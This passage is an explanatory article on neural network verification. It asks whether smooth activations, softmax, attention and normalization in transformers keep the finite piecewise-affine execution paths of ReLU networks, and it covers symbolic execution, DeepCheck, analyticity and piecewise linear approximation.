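# Do smooth activations, softmax and attention have execution paths like a ReLU network?

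## What is a path through a ReLU network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are learned from examples during training. Each layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, then applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to every entry of the result. The multiplication and addition together are called an affine map. Each entry, with the arithmetic that produces it, is a neuron. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

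Some researchers want to prove properties of networks, such as that no small change to a photograph can alter the label a network gives it. They often treat a ReLU network as a program made of if-statements. Each input takes one route through these statements, and along that route the network is an affine map. Large language models fit this description less easily because they are transformers, a kind of network that relies on smooth activation functions, ratios, and products of quantities that all depend on the input. Which proof methods work on a language model depends on how much of the description still applies.

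### Symbolic execution

The idea of a path comes from software testing. An ordinary test runs a program on chosen numbers. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) describes running the program instead on symbols that stand for any numbers, so that its variables hold formulas. The paper's simplest example is a procedure that adds three integers. It returns 9 when run on 1, 3 and 5, and a + b + c when run on the symbols a, b and c. The single symbolic run covers every possible input because the order of the steps never depends on the numbers.

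When the symbols could make an if-statement's test either true or false, the execution forks. One copy follows the "then" branch, another follows the "else" branch, and each records its assumption about the test. The assumptions along a path form its path condition, which an input must satisfy to follow that path. The condition starts as "true" and gains a clause at every fork. King showed that every completed path has at least one real input that follows it, and that no input satisfies the conditions of two different paths.

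A constraint solver checks whether a branch is possible by looking for values that satisfy a set of formulas or showing that none exist. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of a function that doubles its input x and checks whether the result equals 12. For the branch where it does, the path condition is 2x = 12, and the solver returns x = 6.

How well symbolic execution works depends on the form of the path conditions as well as their number, because the solver has to be able to handle them. *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*, a review of three decades of the technique, gives an example in which the program squares a number y, takes the remainder after division by 50, and compares it with x. A solver that cannot handle nonlinear arithmetic cannot solve this condition. Testers can put a concrete value in place of y, say 7, and solve x = 49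 instead, but they may then miss other paths that real inputs take. Bailey and Nicholas still count nonlinear arithmetic among the hard cases.

### The ReLU as an if-statement

The ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, can be written in code as an if-else statement that returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, used this translation to turn a whole network into a program they could execute symbolically. Either branch can handle z = 0, since both return 0 there; *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) attributes this to the continuity of the function.

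A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the translation works:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The network computes the distance $|x_1 - x_2|$. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a continuous version of "exclusive or", because when each input is 0 or 1, it returns 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are equal.

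On the concrete input (1, 0), the differences $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ are 1 and −1. The first neuron outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and the network outputs 1. A symbolic run along the same path computes with formulas instead of numbers. The first neuron is on, which adds the assumption $x_1 - x_2 > 0$. The second is off, which adds the assumption $x_2 - x_1 \le 0$ and replaces that neuron's formula with zero. The network's output is therefore $x_1 - x_2$ for every input with $x_1 > x_2$.

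The list of which ReLUs are on and which are off for a given input is its activation pattern. Two neurons allow four patterns:

| h₁ | h₂ | Path condition | Inputs that satisfy it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 | the half-plane x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ − x₁ > 0 | the half-plane x₂ > x₁ | x₂ − x₁ |
| off | off | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 | the line x₁ = x₂ | 0 |
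| on | on | x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₂ − x₁ > 0 | none | (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) = 0, never used |

Only the two half-planes are open sets, meaning that each of their points is surrounded by a small disc of inputs with the same pattern. The line has no width, and its pattern depends on how a neuron at exactly zero is classified. Schlüter and colleagues count such a neuron as on, so the line has the pattern "on, on" and no input has the pattern "off, off". *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts it as both on and off, so all four patterns hold on the line. The output there is 0 under every convention.

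The same reasoning works at any size. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or by 0. For a network with one hidden layer this gives

$$f(x) = W_2 D\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ the constant vectors, and D a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. More layers add more matrices of both kinds. Affine maps applied one after another make an affine map, so even a neuron deep inside the network tests the sign of an affine function of the original inputs. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) builds on this fact: inputs with the same activation pattern share the same matrices D and follow the same computational path.

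### What the paths make provable

Everything that follows turns on three properties of ReLU networks.

1. There are finitely many paths. A network with N ReLUs has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes.
2. On each path, the output is an affine function of the input.
3. Each path condition is linear: a list of linear inequalities in the input. The inputs that satisfy it form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and Schlüter and colleagues proved that these polyhedra fill the input space without overlapping.

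A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network is one affine function. The two-neuron network has two linear regions, one on each side of the line. In a larger network, neighbouring paths can share an affine function, so the network may have fewer linear regions than paths.

With these properties, a finite calculation can settle a question about infinitely many inputs. Suppose both inputs of the small network lie between 0 and 1, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1. On the path $x_1 > x_2$, a violation would need $x_1 - x_2 > 1$, which is impossible when $x_1$ is at most 1 and $x_2$ is at least 0. The same argument with the inputs swapped rules out a violation on the path $x_2 > x_1$, and the output is 0 when $x_1 = x_2$, so the claim holds. If the claim were instead that the output never exceeds 0.5, a solver working on $x_1 > x_2$ could return the counterexample (1,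 0).

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always ends with a correct yes or no. Checking every path of a ReLU network is both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic. But computers round numbers, and Bailey and Nicholas report that many solvers treat rounded arithmetic only approximately.

Cruder methods can keep soundness and lose completeness. In the small network, each hidden neuron separately lies between 0 and 1, so their sum cannot exceed 2. That bound is correct, but it cannot prove the true claim that the output stays at or below 1, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons are never on together. (Software testers use "complete" differently, for a search that reaches every path some input can take.)

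There are soon too many patterns to check one by one. Practical verifiers fix one neuron at a time as on or off, compute bounds for what remains, and discard whole groups of patterns when the bounds already show whether the property being checked holds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes most modern verifiers this way, so their basic step is still to fix a neuron as on or off.

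### DeepCheck

Gopinath and colleagues tested their system, DeepCheck, on a small network that classified handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset with 92 percent accuracy. The network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by four layers of ten neurons. DeepCheck ran the translated program on one image, followed only the path that image took, and tracked each pixel's coefficient in each neuron's formula. This produced an affine expression in the 784 pixels for each digit the network could output.

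DeepCheck used these expressions to rank the pixels by how much they mattered to the answer, multiplying each pixel's coefficient by its value. It could also use them to search for attacks, which are small changes to an image that make the network misclassify it. To do this, it treated one pixel as unknown and kept the other 783 fixed, which reduced the path condition to inequalities in a single variable. It then added the constraint that a wrong digit score highest and passed the problem to the solver Z3.

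All ten images in the experiment, one for each digit, had at least one pixel that could produce a wrong answer when changed alone. The image of a 7 had 47 such pixels. The image of a 3 had only one, and turning it black made the network answer 8. Finding that pixel took 346 attempts when searching in order from the top left corner and 21 when searching in order of importance. For nine of the ten images, changing some pair of the four pixels ranked most important also produced a wrong answer.

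DeepCheck was tested on ten images and one small network, so the results show only that the method is feasible. It searched only for altered images that keep the original's activation pattern. Any attack it finds is real, but when it finds none, the network may still fail on an altered image that switches even one neuron on or off.

Gopinath and colleagues also noted that "typically the networks have no branching", an obstacle that matters for every other kind of network too. The hardware performs the same multiplications, additions and maxima for every image, and only the translation adds if-statements. If max counts as a basic operation like addition, King's remark about the adding procedure applies and one symbolic run covers all inputs. That run produces a single formula full of nested maxima, which leaves all the difficulty to the solver. Splitting each maximum into two cases is worthwhile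 because both cases are affine, but a smooth activation function can't be split into affine cases this way.

### Decisions and chains of weights

The literature also uses "path" in another sense. In *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) and *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025), a path is a chain of connected neurons through the network, and it is active when every ReLU along it is on. An input follows only one sequence of on/off decisions, but it usually activates many chains at once. In an example from the second paper, the network has hidden layers of two, two and three neurons, and one activation pattern leaves two of the twelve chains active.

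The decisions determine which chains are active, and the active chains determine the coefficients of the affine function. Gopinath and colleagues wrote the coefficient of an input $x_j$ in an output as the sum, over the active chains from $x_j$ to that output, of the product of each chain's weights. In the two-neuron network, $x_1$ reaches y through $h_1$ with product 1 · 1 = 1, and through $h_2$ with product (−1) · 1 = −1. When $x_1 > x_2$, $h_2$ is off and only the chain through $h_1$ is active, so the coefficient of $x_1$ is 1. The same sum for $x_2$ gives −1, so the output is $x_1 - x_2$, as in the table. From here on, "path" alone means the sequence of decisions, and "chain of weights" means the route from input to output.

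### The operations of a transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately.

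The feed-forward layer of the original transformer was an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer, so that part had paths in the full sense. Later models replaced the ReLU with smooth relatives. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most z. The ReLU also has this form, z times a gate, with a gate of exactly 0 or exactly 1. The gates Φ and σ slide from near 0 to near 1 as z grows. At z = 1 the ReLU returns 1, the GELU about 0.84 and the SiLU about 0.73; at z = −1 they return 0, about −0.16 and about −0.27. Far from zero all three nearly agree.

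Many language models go a step further and let one part of the layer gate another. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several such gated units, among them SwiGLU, whose feed-forward layer is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2,$$

with three weight matrices W, V and $W_2$, and with ⊗ for multiplication entry by entry. Gated layers predicted missing text better than plain ReLU or GELU layers of the same size, a success for which Shazeer offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families of language models all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

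In the attention layer, three weight matrices turn the vector $x_i$ of each token into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer then computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The number $s_{ij}$ is the score of token j for the query of token i. It is bilinear: linear in the query while the key stays fixed, and linear in the key while the query stays fixed, but not linear in both together. The middle formula is softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one for each query. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attention output $o_i$ is the average of the values under these weights. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such computations side by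 side in each layer, called heads, and combined their outputs with another weight matrix.

In a model that generates text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The attention layer enforces this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. This hard on/off choice depends only on the tokens' positions, not their content.

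Image classifiers also use softmax, as a last step that turns the final outputs into probabilities. DeepCheck could leave it out because softmax preserves the order of its inputs and the label depends only on which output is largest. Attention applies softmax partway through the computation, and later layers use the exact weights it produces.

A block also adds the input of each layer to that layer's output, which is harmless to the path view, and it keeps the size of the vectors under control by normalizing them. Layer normalization, which *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced, shifts and rescales the entries of a vector a. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, simplified it to RMSNorm by dropping the shift:

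$$\mathrm{LN}(a)_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i - \mathrm{mean}(a)}{\mathrm{sd}(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(a)_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j a_j^2}}.$$

Here n is the number of entries, sd(a) is their standard deviation, and $g_i$ is a learned factor. Both versions divide each entry by a quantity that depends on all the entries.

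## Which properties of a path do GELU, softmax and attention lack?

Checking a ReLU network path by path works because the network has finitely many paths, each with linear path conditions and an affine output. The operations of a transformer block depart from these properties to different degrees. The table below describes each operation as a function of the vectors that enter its layer. A piece is a set of inputs on which the operation follows one formula that contains no maximum or if-statement.

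| Operation | Pieces | Output on each piece | Conditions between pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map; adding a layer's input to its output | 1 | affine | none |
| ReLU neuron | 2 | affine | linear |
| GELU or SiLU neuron | 1 | curved, affine on no interval | none |
| Score of a query and a key | 1 | quadratic polynomial | none |
| Softmax of the scores | 1 | ratio of exponentials | none |
| Average of the values under the attention weights | 1 | weights times values | none |
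| ReLU of a score, in place of softmax | 2 | zero or quadratic | quadratic |
| Gated unit with a ReLU gate | 2 | zero or quadratic | linear |
| Gated unit with a SiLU gate (SwiGLU) | 1 | SiLU times an affine function | none |
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | 1 | quotient with a square root | none |

Most of these operations have a finite number of paths. Like King's adding procedure, they have just one, and its condition is "true". However, their output on that path is not affine, and for the smooth activations, dividing the inputs into smaller regions does not make it affine.

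### Why smooth activations have no linear regions

A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. If such a function is affine on some open interval, it is affine everywhere.

To see why, suppose that f is analytic and equals an affine function on an open interval. Their difference g is also analytic, and it is zero on that interval. Suppose the interval on which g is zero can be extended to the right only as far as a point b. All derivatives of g are zero just to the left of b, and they are continuous, so they are zero at b too. These derivatives determine the coefficients of the power series of g around b, so the series is zero and g stays zero a little way past b, which contradicts the choice of b. The same argument works to the left, so g is zero everywhere and f is affine everywhere.

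*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves from the power series of the exponential that GELU and SiLU are analytic. An analytic function that is affine on one interval is affine everywhere. GELU and SiLU are not affine everywhere, because they approach zero on the far left and grow like z on the far right, so neither is affine on any interval. A direct calculation confirms this for GELU, whose second derivative is $\varphi(z)(2 - z^2)$, where φ is the standard normal density, and is zero only at $z = \pm\sqrt{2}$.

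Smoothness alone is not enough for this argument. An activation could be exactly 0 below −1 and exactly z above 1, with an infinitely differentiable transition in between, and still have two linear regions. It would not be analytic, because no power series can describe it around the point where the exact zero ends. The argument also doesn't apply to the ReLU, which is not analytic at its corner.

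The result extends from single neurons to whole models. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer made of analytic parts is analytic in its weights and in the vectors that represent its input tokens, because sums, products, compositions and quotients of analytic functions are analytic, as long as no denominator is zero. Softmax is analytic because its denominator, a sum of exponentials, is never zero. Normalization is analytic if the layer adds a small positive constant under the square root, as implementations usually do. All 18 language models whose activations the paper lists, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, use analytic ones.

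They used the theorem to show that two different prompts almost never leave a model in the same final state, but one of its ingredients also settles whether a transformer has linear regions. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of zero volume. The difference between a transformer and an affine function is analytic, so the two agree either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. A language model whose last layer normalizes its vectors cannot agree with an affine function everywhere. Normalization keeps the output bounded, and a bounded affine function is constant, so the model would have to ignore its prompt. The model therefore has no linear regions, however small.

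The two-neuron network from the previous section shows what replaces them. With GELU in place of ReLU and $d = x_1 - x_2$, its output is

$$y = \mathrm{GELU}(d) + \mathrm{GELU}(-d) = d\,\Phi(d) - d\,\big(1 - \Phi(d)\big) = d\,\big(2\Phi(d) - 1\big).$$

This formula covers every input without a condition, whereas the ReLU network needed a table of four patterns. It is a rounded version of the distance |d|: 0 at d = 0, about 0.19 at d = 0.5 and about 0.68 at d = 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, the claim that the output never exceeds 1 is still true, because |d| is at most 1 and the factor $2\Phi(d) - 1$ lies between −1 and 1. The claim that it never exceeds 0.5 is still false, with the same counterexample (1, 0). But proving the bound of 1 now requires a fact about Φ, while the ReLU version required only linear inequalities. The proof is easy enough with one variable and one curve, but a solver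 for linear inequalities can't do it, and in a deep network the curves are nested inside one another.

### Attention with ReLU in place of softmax

Some operations keep finitely many pieces and lose only their flatness. A squared ReLU is a simple case, with one piece at zero and one that is a parabola. Lai, Lim and Liu (2024), in *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline*, showed that attention behaves similarly once a ReLU replaces softmax:

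$$o_i = \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(s_{ij})\,v_j.$$

Queries, keys and values are affine functions of the token vectors. A score multiplies a query by a key, so it is a quadratic polynomial. The ReLU keeps the score if it is positive and otherwise replaces it with zero. The result is then multiplied by a value, which has degree one, so the output is a cubic polynomial on each region where the scores' signs are fixed. A continuous function made of polynomial pieces is usually called a spline.

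Suppose two tokens are represented by the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and every weight is 1. The output for the first token is $x_1^3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 x_2)\,x_2$. It equals $x_1^3 + x_1 x_2^2$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, and $x_1^3$ when they have opposite signs. The inputs with the same sign fill two opposite quadrants of the plane, which together are not a polyhedron. If the queries and keys also contain constants, the score can become $x_1 x_2 - 1$, and the boundary between the pieces is then a hyperbola.

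Further layers keep the number of pieces finite but raise the degree quickly. Multiplying two splines adds their degrees, while feeding one into another multiplies them. An ordinary ReLU feed-forward layer has degree one and leaves the degree unchanged, so t blocks give a spline of degree at most $3^t$, which is 531,441 for twelve blocks. The degree of the polynomials in the path conditions can grow in the same way. A path in this model is still a list of on/off decisions, but following one no longer leads to a linear problem.

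Lai and colleagues also asked about the converse: can a ReLU transformer represent every continuous function that is polynomial on finitely many pieces, where polynomial inequalities define the pieces? Their construction begins with the identity

$$xy = x\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - x\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-y),$$

which lets attention layers multiply any two inputs. Repeating this produces every product of inputs up to any chosen degree, and a ReLU network can then take maxima and minima of weighted sums of these products. A transformer can therefore represent any function of the form

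$$f = \max_i \min_j f_{ij},$$

with finitely many polynomials $f_{ij}$. The Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture, which has its roots in a paper of 1956, held that every continuous piecewise polynomial function has this form. If it were true, the converse would hold in full.

Lai and Lim (2025), in *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is true for splines*, proved the conjecture for pieces bounded by linear inequalities, in any number of variables and for polynomials of any degree. Lai, Lim and Ren (2026), in *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false*, disproved it in general with a counterexample that has curved boundaries. They found the counterexample with the help of several language models and verified it in the proof checker Lean.

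The function takes two symmetric 5 × 5 matrices X and Y, which together have thirty free entries. Let h be the smallest of forty quadratic expressions in these entries, chosen so that the product XY is invertible wherever h is positive. The function equals h where both h and the determinant of X are positive, and zero elsewhere. It is continuous because the determinant cannot change sign while h stays positive. If the function had a max-min formula, the signs of finitely many polynomials of degree at most two would determine whether the function is positive. But for every such list of polynomials, there are two points where all their signs agree and the determinant is positive at one point and negative at the other.

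ReLU transformers without normalization can therefore represent every continuous piecewise polynomial function with flat-sided pieces, and some but not all of those with curved pieces. This matters little for proofs about a given transformer, which rely on the fact that such a transformer has finitely many polynomial pieces. That fact doesn't depend on the conjecture.

The larger limitation is that language models use softmax. The word "smoothed" in the title of the 2024 paper suggests that softmax merely rounds off the corners of the ReLU, but Lai, Lim and Liu themselves call it a poor proxy. It is closer to a smooth version of choosing the largest entry, and unlike the ReLU it makes each weight depend on every score for the same query. It also never turns a token off. Its weights are positive for all finite scores, so apart from the fixed mask on later tokens there is no sign test that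 could divide the inputs into pieces. (Sparsemax, a substitute for softmax, does have finitely many affine pieces.)

### Products and normalization

Smooth functions are not the only obstacle. Shazeer's gated units include one with a ReLU as the gate, and it already breaks the affine output. Take the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)\,(x_1 + x_2).$$

When $x_1 > x_2$, the gate is on and the output is $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is quadratic even though the activation pattern is fixed and its condition is linear. The state of a ReLU in the next layer would depend on the sign of a quadratic function, so path conditions are linear only up to the first product. Attention scores and the product of attention weights and values have the same effect, even without softmax, because each multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

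Normalization does not fit the piecewise polynomial account either, and Lai, Lim and Liu left it out for that reason. For a vector with two entries and learned factors of 1, RMSNorm computes

$$(a_1, a_2) \mapsto \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(a_1, a_2)}{\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}}.$$

Without learned gains, RMSNorm keeps the direction of a two-dimensional vector and sets its length to $\sqrt{2}$, so every output lies on a circle. An affine map sends straight segments to straight segments or single points, but RMSNorm bends almost every segment into an arc. It therefore has no linear region, although its formula contains no exponential.

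Products give polynomials. Normalization also involves division and a square root, but polynomial equations and inequalities can still describe it with an extra variable r for the denominator. The conditions are that r is positive, that $r^2$ equals the mean of the squared entries, and that each output times r equals the corresponding entry times its learned factor. Softmax, GELU and SiLU have no such description, because no finite set of polynomial equations and inequalities defines the exponential function or Φ.

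### How much the sign still tells

A neuron's pre-activation, z, is the input to its activation function. For a ReLU, the sign of z determines the branch. For GELU and SiLU, the sign determines less, but it still determines whether the neuron passes on more or less than half of its input. Both functions multiply z by a gate between 0 and 1. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) notes that these gates never decrease as z increases. Both gates equal 1/2 at zero, so the output lies between z/2 and z when z is positive, and between z/2 and 0 when z is negative.

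The distance from the ReLU is also easy to calculate:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{GELU}(z) = |z|\,\Phi(-|z|), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = |z|\,\sigma(-|z|).$$

Both gaps are symmetric around zero and never negative. Setting their derivatives to zero gives maximum values of about 0.17 for GELU, at z ≈ ±0.75, and about 0.28 for SiLU, at z ≈ ±1.28. The ReLU is zero for negative z, so the largest gap there occurs at the activation's minimum. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) reports the same minimum for SiLU, about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28.

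| Distance of z from zero | Gap to GELU | Gap to SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.170 | 0.241 |
| 1.28 | 0.128 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 0.033 |

The gap is therefore largest near the boundary between on and off, though not at it, and it shrinks much faster for GELU than for SiLU as the input moves away from the boundary. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that GELU becomes the ReLU as the standard deviation s of its normal distribution goes to zero. The largest gap is 0.17s. But the function is still analytic for every positive s, so it has no linear region even when it is arbitrarily close to the ReLU.

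These numbers are enough for a crude but sound proof, which replaces each GELU with a ReLU and allows for the ReLU's output being up to 0.17 too high. In the two-neuron network, the errors add up, and the ReLU version overstates the output by as much as 0.34. In a wide layer, the allowance becomes too large to be useful. With 3,000 hidden neurons and outgoing weights of size 0.05, the errors could shift a single output by 0.17 × 3,000 × 0.05, or about 25. In practice many of the errors would be small or cancel, but a proof that uses only the largest gap must allow for the worst case.

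### Soft membership in regions

Another way to keep the idea of regions is to let an input belong to several of them at once. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, start from the fact that a ReLU chooses the larger of two affine functions, z and 0. Their soft version weights the two functions by softmax:

$$\frac{e^z}{e^z + e^0}\cdot z + \frac{e^0}{e^z + e^0}\cdot 0 = \sigma(z)\,z = \mathrm{SiLU}(z).$$

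In their statistical model, a neuron's inputs come from a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds, one for each region. Assigning an input to the more likely region gives the ReLU. Averaging over both regions, weighted by the probability that the input came from each cloud, gives the SiLU. At z = 1, the probability is 0.73 for the "on" region and 0.27 for the "off" region.

A parameter β between 0 and 1 controls how close the assignment is to all-or-nothing. The resulting activation is swish, $z\,\sigma(\eta z)$, with $\eta = \beta/(1 - \beta)$. Swish approaches the ReLU as β approaches 1, equals the SiLU at β = 1/2, and becomes the linear function z/2 at β = 0. GELU is close to swish with β ≈ 0.63, since Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate it by $z\,\sigma(1.702z)$. They derived GELU from a similar idea, as the average result of keeping z with probability Φ(z) and replacing it with zero otherwise.

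This explains why the smooth activations resemble the ReLU, but it is a weak basis for proofs. The probabilities come from an assumed model of the data, and the network itself is deterministic. At z = 1 it always returns 0.73, which is the output of neither region. A high probability of being in a safe region also wouldn't rule out an attack, since an attacker can choose an unlikely input.

Another problem arises when neurons are combined. Balestriero and Baraniuk first model each neuron separately, each with its own model of how the same input was generated. In the two-neuron network with SiLU gates, treating the neurons as independent gives the pattern "on, on" a probability of σ(d)σ(−d), which is 0.25 at d = 0. In a ReLU network whose neurons are on only above zero, no input has that pattern. Soft membership gives some weight to every one of the $2^N$ patterns, including impossible ones.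 A joint model of the whole layer could account for the dependence between neurons, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. Balestriero and Baraniuk make it manageable by requiring the weight vectors of different neurons to be orthogonal (at right angles). The two-neuron network doesn't meet this requirement, because its vectors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), point in opposite directions.

The averaging also fails in networks with more than one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the output is the average of the patterns' affine outputs under these probabilities. In a second layer, each gate acts on a value that the first layer has already averaged, and a curved function of an average generally differs from the average of the function's values. Balestriero and Baraniuk wanted to explain existing activations and design new ones, not to verify networks, and their experiments measured the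 accuracy of image classifiers.

A proof can describe a gate only by bounds that hold for every admissible input. If a SiLU's pre-activation z provably stays above 5, its gate lies between 0.993 and 1, and its output is within 0.034 of z. If z can fall on either side of zero, the proof has to account for the shape of the SiLU curve.

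## How many straight pieces does it take to imitate a smooth network?

ReLU approximates GELU with two straight pieces, but its error of up to 0.17 is too large for proofs about wide layers. An approximation with more pieces can be closer. Replacing every GELU with one gives a piecewise linear network, which consists of finitely many affine pieces on regions bounded by linear inequalities. Verifiers for ReLU networks can work with such a network. The drawbacks are the number of pieces and the remaining error, which a proof has to include.

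### The error of a straight piece

Suppose a line L meets a smooth function f at both ends of an interval [a, b] of width h. To find the error at a point x in between, choose the constant C so that

$$g(t) = f(t) - L(t) - C\,(t-a)(t-b)$$

is zero at t = x. Then g is zero at a, x and b. Between any two zeros of a smooth function its derivative also has a zero, so g′ has at least two zeros and g″ has at least one, at some point ξ. Since g″ = f″ − 2C, the constant C equals f″(ξ)/2. The size of (x − a)(x − b) is largest at the midpoint, where it is h²/4, so

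$$|f(x) - L(x)| \le \frac{h^2}{8}\,\max|f''|.$$

Halving the width of the pieces therefore divides the error by four.

The second derivative of GELU, φ(z)(2 − z²), has its largest magnitude, about 0.80, at zero. For an error of 0.01, the piece width h can be at most √(8 × 0.01/0.80), or about 0.317, so the range from −4 to 4 takes 26 equal pieces. Beyond that range GELU is within 0.00013 of the ReLU, so one more piece on each side is enough. PUMA, a system for running networks on encrypted data, uses a similar approximation, treating GELU as 0 below −4 and as z above 3, according to *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025).

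Equal pieces are wasteful because GELU bends mostly near zero. A piece can be about √(8ε/|f″|) wide for an error of ε, so the number of pieces is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{8\varepsilon}} \int \sqrt{|f''(z)|}\;dz.$$

For GELU between −4 and 4, the integral is about 2.8, which gives ten pieces for an error of 0.01. The formula is accurate only for small errors, and here nine pieces are enough, with breakpoints on the curve at ±0.15, ±0.48, ±0.8 and ±2.33. With either spacing, an error a hundred times smaller takes about ten times as many pieces. Sasao, Frenzen and Butler (2010), in *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation*, studied such counts for the design of fast arithmetic circuits.

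### Patterns in a layer

If each neuron has k pieces, a layer of n neurons has $k^n$ patterns, compared with $2^n$ for ReLUs. Most of them are infeasible when the layer has few inputs. With two inputs, each breakpoint of a neuron is a line in the plane, and the k − 1 lines of one neuron are parallel. With d inputs, the lines become flat surfaces of dimension d − 1, and they cut the input space into at most

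$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}(k-1)^j$$

regions. For ten neurons and two inputs, the difference is large:

| Pieces per neuron | All patterns | Feasible patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 9 | 3.5 billion | 2,961 |
| 26 | 141 trillion | 28,376 |

When a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals $k^n$ and the argument rules out no patterns. The feed-forward layers of the original transformer had 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden neurons. Most patterns are infeasible there too, but the upper bound on the number of feasible ones is still above $10^{490}$, even for ReLUs. Proofs about small changes to one input involve far fewer patterns, because most neurons stay within one or two pieces.

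Infeasible patterns also take time to rule out, because a verifier can discard a pattern only after finding a contradiction among its linear inequalities. One contradiction can eliminate many patterns at once.

However, the imitation doesn't need a new kind of verifier. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, proved that a continuous piecewise linear function with M breakpoints is a weighted sum of M + 1 ReLUs plus a constant, so the nine-piece GELU becomes nine ReLUs. Nine ReLUs have 512 conceivable on/off patterns, but only nine can occur here because the ReLUs switch in a fixed order as z grows.

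### Products and the sawtooth

Multiplication has two inputs, but an identity reduces it to squares of one variable:

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}.$$

The second derivative of a square is 2 everywhere, so the largest interpolation error on a piece of width h is h²/4, and equal spacing is best. The number of pieces again grows as 1/√ε. Two squares give a product, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, then x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2. If each square is too high by at most δ, the product is off by at most δ/4. An error of 0.01 in the product therefore allows δ = 0.04 and h = 0.4, or ten pieces for each square. An error of 0.0001 takes a hundred pieces for each.

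For queries and keys of length 64, an attention score is the sum of 64 such products divided by 8, and computing it takes 128 squares. Errors of 0.01 per product can add up to an error of 0.08 in the score.

Yarotsky found a way to build the square from very few neurons. His construction starts from a tooth function that rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the right half:

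$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

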